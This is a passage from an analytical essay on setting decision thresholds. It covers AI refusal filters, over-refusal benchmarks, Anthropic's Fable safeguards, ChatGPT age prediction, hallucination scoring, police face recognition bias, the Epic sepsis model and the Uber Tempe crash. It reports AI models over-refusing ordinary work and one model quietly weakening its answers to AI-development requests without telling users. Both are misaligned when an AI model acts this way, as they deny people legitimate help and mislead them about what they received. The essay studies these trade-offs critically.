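| 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10,049 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,499 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 12,999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 201,000 | 59,999 |

If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, as it might be for a rude joke, no filter is best. The loose filter becomes worthwhile at about 12.5 times, and the strict one at about 600. The ratio is far higher than 600 for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A single threshold for rude jokes and weapons will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

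The break-even point of 600 also depends on how common harmful requests are. If there were 1,000 of them instead of 100, the strict filter would refuse only about 60 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped. A service may therefore have good reason to be stricter when it is under attack.

The best threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal. If a weaker model answers instead, and this is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as getting no answer, the strict filter is worthwhile once missing a harmful request is 60 times as bad as refusing a harmless one outright. The case for a strict filter is weaker if people can get equally good help elsewhere, because stopping their requests then prevents little harm.

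### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, an early collection released by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts with its original system prompt, a standing instruction that deployers could keep or remove, and 14 percent without it.

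OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, expanded the method to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. It showed that models that refuse more of the toxic prompts also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested 29 models for *FalseReject* and still found over-refusal in many of them.

These benchmarks are good for comparing models but not for estimating how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because they use prompts chosen as likely to cause one. They also include no information about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested the effect of adding a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus declined nearly 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker,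 compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. That model is now old, but the method would work on any current one. An average refusal rate would hide such a gap.

Another way to measure how much safeguards reduce performance is to run one model with and without them. Anthropic made this possible by selling the same model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer and is open only to approved organizations. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The loss came from cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity.

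Safeguards can also interfere with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know which model answered each prompt.

### Claude Fable and the safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

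Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this approach a "safety margin". The margin also helps against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around safeguards. Many jailbreaks get the user only slightly more than the classifiers would otherwise allow, and with a wide margin, that extra material is usually harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and said it understood this would frustrate users.

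An average of 5 percent is a poor measure of how often the classifiers affect people who do the work they look for. The security specialist Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to get the weaker model (reported in The Context, 2026). Another researcher complained that even a request for a code review had the same effect. Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* collects similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In these reports, words such as "token" or "vulnerability" set off a warning, which then carried over to unrelated sessions. The complaints don't measure how often this happens, but the pattern is plausible because people who defend computer systems use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them.

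Another of Fable 5's restrictions was harder to notice. The model would weaken its own answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours. Users who know that a weaker model has answered can rephrase the request, complain or use another product, but those who unknowingly receive a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, and won't know to report a restriction applied by mistake.

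The threshold soon became stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The classifier also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and described the technique as routine defensive work. By the company's own account, programmers had to put up with more refusals so that the classifier could block something that was not especially dangerous. The benefit was that the government lifted its controls and everyone could use the model again.

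*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch and retraining the classifier, and announced the update in August. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

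That update did more than move a threshold. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a classifier that better separates harmless requests from dangerous ones can reduce both. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks could be avoided without weakening protection. But the drop isn't proof of this, because blocks would also fall if the classifier missed more dangerous requests.

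Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that professionals whose work still triggers the classifiers can apply for Mythos through verification programs. This allows a separate threshold for verified specialists, which makes sense because a request for an exploit is less suspicious from a known security firm. But the programs are for organizations, so a self-employed tester or a hobbyist who finds flaws in free software may have trouble qualifying. Anthropic is also using "account trust signals" for its Opus models, so two people could send the same request and get different treatment.

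### Treating a user as a minor when unsure

OpenAI applies a similar threshold to people instead of requests. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the system predicts that the person is a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. It also treats the person as a minor when the prediction is uncertain or the information is incomplete.

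OpenAI announced this rule before the system existed and explained the priorities behind it. The company wants to "treat our adult users like adults", but puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and accepts that asking some adults for identification compromises their privacy. By the test for implicit ethical decisions, this is a deliberate choice. However, OpenAI's explanations don't state what level of confidence the system requires, and a rule for doubtful cases has little effect if few cases count as doubtful.

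Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. The Decoder applies this rate to about 100 million underage users a week, which would mean roughly 12 million teenagers treated as adults. These errors would have become more serious under OpenAI's planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which the company has since postponed indefinitely.

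A miss rate alone isn't enough to judge the threshold, because lowering the threshold would catch more minors but also misclassify more adults. For every 100 million adult users, each percentage point of false alarms puts a million adults in the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes misclassified adults who have to hand over more personal details to correct the system's mistake.

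ChatGPT's age prediction system can overrule the date of birth a user entered, and can move someone who has been using the adult version for some time. To correct a mistake, the user gives a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI. Age verification isn't available for every account, though OpenAI says that adults the system has moved can verify at any time. A strict default is easier to defend when the people it misclassifies can easily reverse it, so the share of adults who try to verify and fail matters as much as the share the system misclassifies.

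The threshold is also only as useful as the protections it triggers. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens and began giving it to every user under 18 that it could detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The product refused explicit sexual role play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, the parents received no alerts. Correctly identifying a teenager in that situation as under 18 would therefore have made little difference.

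### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that is unsure of a fact also needs a threshold for when to guess and when to say it doesn't know. The threshold rule applies if we treat answering as the action, a wrong answer as a false alarm, and a withheld correct answer as a miss. If giving a wrong drug dose is nine times as harmful as withholding a correct one, the model should give a dose only when it is more than 90 percent sure. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess.

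Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to get models that guess, even if nobody decided that a wrong answer does no more harm than saying "I don't know."

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures what share of them it answers wrongly. In autumn 2026, that share ranged from 4 to 59 percent among leading models.

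The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59 percent, gives 236 wrong answers and declines to answer 164 times. The second, with a rate of 4 percent, gives 16 wrong answers and declines to answer 384 times. The first model's users are much more likely to act on something false.

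A model can lower its error rate by declining more questions, including some it would have answered correctly, so a buyer should also look at the number of correct answers. The right balance depends on the use. Someone brainstorming names for a shop loses nothing from a bad guess, while a pharmacist may not have time to check every answer. A deployer can tell the model in the system prompt how harmful a wrong answer would be, but then has to test whether the instruction works, because small models were bad at taking the consequences of errors into account in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues.

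### Strict or permissive by default?

The argument for strict defaults is that some harms can't be undone. A biological weapon would kill people who had no say in the threshold, whereas a programmer who gets a weaker model only loses some time. A provider that starts too strict will also hear complaints from users and can loosen the filter, as Anthropic did in biology, but people harmed because a filter let a dangerous request through may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

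False alarms can cause the same kind of harm that the filter is meant to prevent. If the filter stops a hospital's security team from getting help finding a flaw in its software, the flaw stays open to attackers. Passing a request to a weaker model isn't automatically safe either. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

Supporters of permissive defaults argue first that nearly everyone a filter stops is harmless. They can add that deployers know their users better than the provider does. Google gives the example of a developer writing dialogue for a video game, who may reasonably allow more content that sounds dangerous. Supporters can also argue that if other models offer the same help, a refusal mainly sends people elsewhere.

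But many deployers will never adjust the default, just as most people in the router surveys kept theirs, so it won't reflect what those deployers know about their users. A provider can also test the argument about other models. Anthropic did so after the Amazon report by giving the same task to weaker models, which succeeded. When weaker models fail at a task, a refusal does keep something out of a dangerous user's reach.

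The stronger position is to be strict about a short list of catastrophic harms and permissive about most other things, because the break-even point between refusing and answering is so different for the two. Fixed protections can cover the short list, but a deployer still has to choose a threshold for everything else. A school's homework helper for ten-year-olds and a tool for crime novelists, both built on a recent Gemini model, start with the same filters switched off. The school should probably turn several of them on and accept that some questions about wars will be refused, while the novelists would find those refusals a nuisance.

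## Setting match and alert thresholds in policing and hospitals

Complaints will reveal few of the errors made by police photo searches and hospital warning systems. A person whose old custody photo comes up in a search usually doesn't know that anyone ran one, and a patient whom a warning system fails to flag doesn't know there was a score. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, by contrast, the user sees the refusal and can complain.

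### What the scores measure

A *match score* is a particular program's measure of how alike two faces are. It isn't the probability that they belong to the same person, and 0.8 in one product doesn't mean the same as 0.8 in another. An *alert score* estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. The threshold rule assumes calibrated probabilities, so anyone applying it first has to measure how often pairs of faces with a given match score belong to the same person, or how often patients with a given alert score have or develop the condition.

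The number of people wrongly flagged at a lower threshold also depends on their group, because the same software can give systematically higher scores to strangers from one group than from another.

### Amazon Rekognition and the 80 percent default

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The ACLU left the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported for the ACLU that the software matched 28 members with photos of other people.

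People of color made up 39 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress, according to Connecticut Public (2018). That works out to false matches for about one in ten members of color and one in 25 other members. All 28 false matches had confidence scores of at least 80 percent.

Amazon replied that an 80 percent threshold was fine for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that the ACLU should have raised it for this purpose. It recommended 95 percent in a statement to Courthouse News, and soon afterwards 99 percent for police work. A stricter setting would have produced fewer false matches, as Amazon said, but a police force that didn't change the default would have searched at 80 percent. Amazon could have prevented this by making customers choose a threshold before they searched for suspects.

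The advice to use a higher confidence threshold also made little difference to a customer that didn't use one. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Its officers looked at the closest matches regardless of their scores. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, saying it wanted to give Congress time to pass rules, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

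### The UK police threshold, raised and lowered again

British police use face recognition mostly on pictures they already have, such as a still from a shop's camera. They compare these with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. A trained operator reviews the software's list of possible matches and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence.

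The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how errors change with the threshold. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, so a failure to return them was a miss. In another 3,914 the person wasn't in it, so any face the software returned was a false match.

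| Threshold | Real matches found | False matches: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Suppose the police search for 1,000 people who are in the database and 1,000 who aren't. At the laboratory's overall rates, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more of the people who are in the database and returns a wrong face for 25 more of those who aren't. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds only 5 more people and returns a wrong face for another 104. The step after that finds 3 more and returns a wrong face for another 195.

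These averages combine groups for which the trade-off is very different. If everyone in the example were a Black woman, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would find 14 more people and produce 87 more searches with a false match. If everyone were a white man, it would find 18 more people and produce no additional searches with a false match.

Comparing thresholds requires the false match rates themselves, because ratios between groups can be misleading. At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, while at 0.70 they were only about five times as common. Yet the lower threshold is far worse for Black women, because it gives a wrong face in 72 percent of searches, compared with 10 percent at 0.80.

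At a very strict threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17 percent of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 1 percent of the Asian men. Whether this disadvantages Black men depends on why the police are searching. A miss helps a suspect avoid arrest, but it may leave a missing person unidentified.

A false match harms someone in the database who may now become a suspect, usually someone of the same group as the person in the camera still. The number of people harmed therefore also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 for a set of searches that matched the makeup of police arrests. Black women made up 9 percent of the top false candidates in that set, compared with 37 percent when every group was searched for equally often. They were still heavily overrepresented, because they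 made up only about 1 percent of the arrests.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

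That drop is the best argument for the reversal. At 25,000 searches a month, it would mean about 10,500 more searches without a lead, some of them in serious cases. The police could also say that trained people check every result, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

But these figures are for potential matches, and nobody seems to have published how many of the lost ones were correct. In the laboratory, even the strictest threshold found only about 7 percentage points fewer real matches than 0.80 did. The test photos were good, though, and a blurred street image will score lower, so the police probably lost both false matches and real ones. They knew how many leads they would lose, but not how useful those leads were. They could have found out by investigating a sample of the results that only the lower threshold returned.

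In its documents, the NPCC weighed the reduction in bias against "operational effectiveness", so by the test for implicit ethical decisions this was a deliberate choice, though it was made privately. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just heard of the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

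The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use. But the Home Office did say that the operational setting finds a real match in over 99 percent of searches when the person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else.

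### Where the UK case stood in 2026

The defense of the lower threshold depends on officers checking the results, but in November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that they didn't always do so. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and in a few cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on matches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports these findings from the Guardian's coverage, and adds that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

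The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent of them returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software. This is higher than the 56 percent from before the brief change, which suggests that the strict setting is not back in use, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

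Better software could ease the trade-off. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports Cognitec's claim that the upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the Idemia algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. The same document leaves later changes to the national settings to the police, "as a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the new threshold for the same reason they lowered the old one.

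That may change. A week before the inspectors' findings were published, the government announced plans for a law on these technologies and an independent body with powers to enforce standards, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It is not yet clear whether that body will be able to overrule a threshold.

### The Epic sepsis model

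Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics can save the patient's life. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplies a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals choose the risk score at which staff get an alert.

Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a *sensitivity* (share of real cases caught) of 33 percent. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so only 12 percent of flagged stays involved sepsis. As with rare harmful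 requests to a chatbot, most alerts were false because most patients didn't have the condition.

Even a correct alert may add nothing if the doctors already know. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged hadn't received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. At ten minutes per assessment, that is more than six hours of work for each such patient. A hospital might well think this worthwhile, but it needs enough staff time to do it, and nurses who see repeated false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

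Epic objected that the study hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But tuning the threshold couldn't have fixed the main problem, which was that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Wong and colleagues also measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, which doesn't depend on any threshold. It did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported. A lower threshold would have caught more of the missed patients, but it would also have added many more false alerts.

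In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients first. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects sepsis already, so a model that relies on those orders partly predicts what the doctor has just decided.

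Later studies of the original model show how much this can inflate the results. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that the model did no better than guessing once they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognized the illness. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it at nine hospitals in one network, where the same measure of accuracy ranged from 55 to 73 percent.

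The model's alerts did speed up treatment in a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and not for others. Patients with alerts got antibiotics after a little over two hours on average, compared with about three for the rest. Pharmacists could act on an alert at once by preparing the drug, so a threshold that produces too many alerts for one department may be workable in another. Hospitals that use the revised model still need to test it on their own patients, because they can't tell from these studies how many alerts it will produce.

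### Choosing a threshold by group errors and workload

These cases suggest choosing a threshold by measuring both kinds of error for each group at a few candidate settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* does this for a live system that scans passersby, comparing three thresholds on two sizes of watchlist. At the two stricter settings, 55 and 63, the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

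When the laboratory tested the police database at a threshold of 0.85, false matches occurred in 1.2 percent of searches for Black women and in none for white women. The laboratory considered the differences too small to be significant, but that can simply mean the test was too small. With hundreds of thousands of searches a year, a gap of that size could affect a lot of people.

The team then has to count the staff time. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients a month, and 70 of them have sepsis. Twenty of the 70 need an interpreter, and the model catches fewer of them because their records contain less about their symptoms. A nurse spends 15 minutes on each alert.

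| Threshold | Patients flagged | Found, no interpreter (of 50) | Found, interpreter (of 20) | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 40 | 12 | 75 |
| Middle | 180 | 34 | 8 | 45 |
| High | 90 | 26 | 4 | 22.5 |

With 45 hours to spare, the ward can staff the middle threshold but not the low one. The low threshold would identify ten more patients for 30 more hours of work. Those three hours per patient are worthwhile if even a few of them would otherwise have gone untreated, so the hospital should ask whether it can pay for the extra hours before treating the ward's current staffing as a limit. If it can't, choosing the low threshold would be a mistake, because staff would leave many of the alerts unanswered.

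The table also shows that at every threshold the model finds a smaller share of the patients who need an interpreter than of those who don't. At the middle setting it finds 40 percent of the first group and 68 percent of the second. The low setting narrows the gap, to 60 and 80 percent. A nurse could also check every patient who needs an interpreter as soon as they arrive, which would help them without adding alerts for everyone else. In policing, a separate threshold for each ethnic group could make false matches equally common across groups, but the software would first have to sort people by race, which many would find objectionable in itself.

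The measurements should be taken where the system will run, and someone has to repeat them. Wong and colleagues found in a second study that the share of patients who set off the Epic model's alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent across 24 US hospitals in the spring of 2020. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off.

Local measurement usually justifies a local threshold in a hospital, but the case for local thresholds is weaker when police forces share a database. If each force set its own threshold, a person's chance of becoming a suspect by mistake would depend on which force ran the search, and forces that wanted more leads could choose the most permissive value. A single national threshold, tested on the kinds of images forces actually submit, avoids both problems.

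Every candidate threshold will leave some errors, so a named person should state how many remain and accept them. At the invented hospital, the medical director might sign a statement that the middle threshold will miss 28 patients with sepsis a month, 12 of whom need an interpreter, and that the hospital declined to fund the 30 hours that would have found ten of them. If the director is unwilling to sign, that is a good reason to reconsider the budget.

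## Setting braking and driving-style parameters in automated vehicles

An automated car that detects something in the road may have only a second or two before it is too late to stop. That leaves little time for a person to check whether the danger is real, as a nurse can after a sepsis alert. The car may be hit from behind if it brakes unnecessarily, or may kill someone if it fails to brake. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance how hard it may brake, how fast the braking may build up and how much evidence of danger it needs.

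Much of the public debate about self-driving cars has concerned the trolley case, a rare situation in which a car can't avoid a crash and has to hit one person or another. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that everyday situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. These situations happen constantly, and every car with the same software handles them the same way. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the road transport researcher Noah Goodall argues that all driving involves some risk, so a car's ordinary movements already divide risk between people. For example, a car that keeps to the left of its lane to stay clear of a truck gets closer to whoever is on its left.

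Geoff Keeling argued in a 2020 article that trolley cases can inform the ethics of automated vehicles even if they never happen. They may help in choosing principles, but a developer can't use them to choose a braking limit.

Small differences in routine driving matter when a fleet is large. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, put the mileage of the robotaxi company Waymo at about two million miles a week. If a more cautious setting prevented one injury every ten million miles, that would be about ten fewer injuries a year at that mileage.

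### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States without assigning legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

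The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

The automated driving system in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, because its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained the human operators behind the wheel to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks.

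The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²) or a *jerk* above 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³). Braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph every second. Jerk is the rate at which the braking builds up, and at 5 m/s³ a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

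In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers unnecessarily.

After that second, the car braked up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

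The design therefore relied on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

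Uber had done little to ensure that its human safeguard worked. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber expected staff to follow company norms instead, such as "We have a bias for action and accountability".

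Uber deliberately chose the one-second delay to avoid needless braking. The investigators mention no comparison between the harm from needless braking and the harm to people the car would hit, and they found the company's risk assessment inadequate. On that evidence, Uber made an implicit ethical decision when it set the delay.

### How much each braking limit mattered

The recorded speeds can be used to estimate how other settings would have changed the crash. The car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second) 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22.3 meters from the point of impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The estimates below ignore brake lag, the short delay before brakes take hold, and assume that she would still have been in the way when the car arrived.

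For steady braking at a rate *a* over a distance *d*, the remaining speed *v* follows from the starting speed *v*₀:

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

Braking at 7 m/s² from 19.3 m/s, with 22.3 meters between them, the SUV would have hit her at 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph (the square root of 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3). Police tests found that it could brake at 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) on that road, which would have stopped it in 20.7 meters, just short of her.

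With the jerk limit, the braking starts at zero and builds up, so after *t* seconds the car has lost 2.5*t*² meters per second. It would have covered the 22.3 meters in about 1.23 seconds and lost only 3.8 meters per second, so the impact would have been at about 35 mph. The braking would have reached about 6 m/s² by then, so the 7 m/s² limit would have had no effect.

Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published a widely used risk curve in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011). It puts a pedestrian's average risk of death at 10 percent at an impact speed of 23 mph, 25 percent at 32 mph and 50 percent at 42 mph. The other risks in the table are estimated from those points.

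| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph | about 40% |
| Brakes at once, within both limits | 35 mph | about 30% |
| Brakes at once, jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 10% |
| Brakes at once at 7 m/s², no jerk limit | 17 mph | about 5% |
| Brakes at once as hard as the road allows | Stops 1.6 meters short | none |

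Engineers often limit jerk to keep passengers comfortable, so a reviewer might easily treat the limit as a technical detail. In this case, removing it would have reduced the risk of death far more than braking a second earlier with the limit in place. A low jerk limit benefits people in the car and in the vehicle behind but increases the risk to the person in front.

Changing only one of Uber's settings would have made little difference. If Uber had removed only the delay before braking, the car still wouldn't have braked hard, because it couldn't have prevented the collision within its braking limits. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften an impact, the braking would have started when the car was 3.5 meters from Herzberg. Even the hardest possible braking would then have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph. A sensitivity test that changed one setting at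 a time could have made each one look harmless.

Brake lag makes the real results somewhat worse than the estimates. Each tenth of a second of lag adds 1.9 meters to the stopping distance at that speed, which would turn the full stop into an impact at about 5 mph. But a braking car also arrives later, which gives the pedestrian more time to get clear. Braking at 7 m/s² would have given Herzberg another 0.4 seconds.

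Simulations by Volvo suggest that the extra time could have saved Herzberg. The SUV's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them, usually because it had slowed enough for her to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

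Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing center, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

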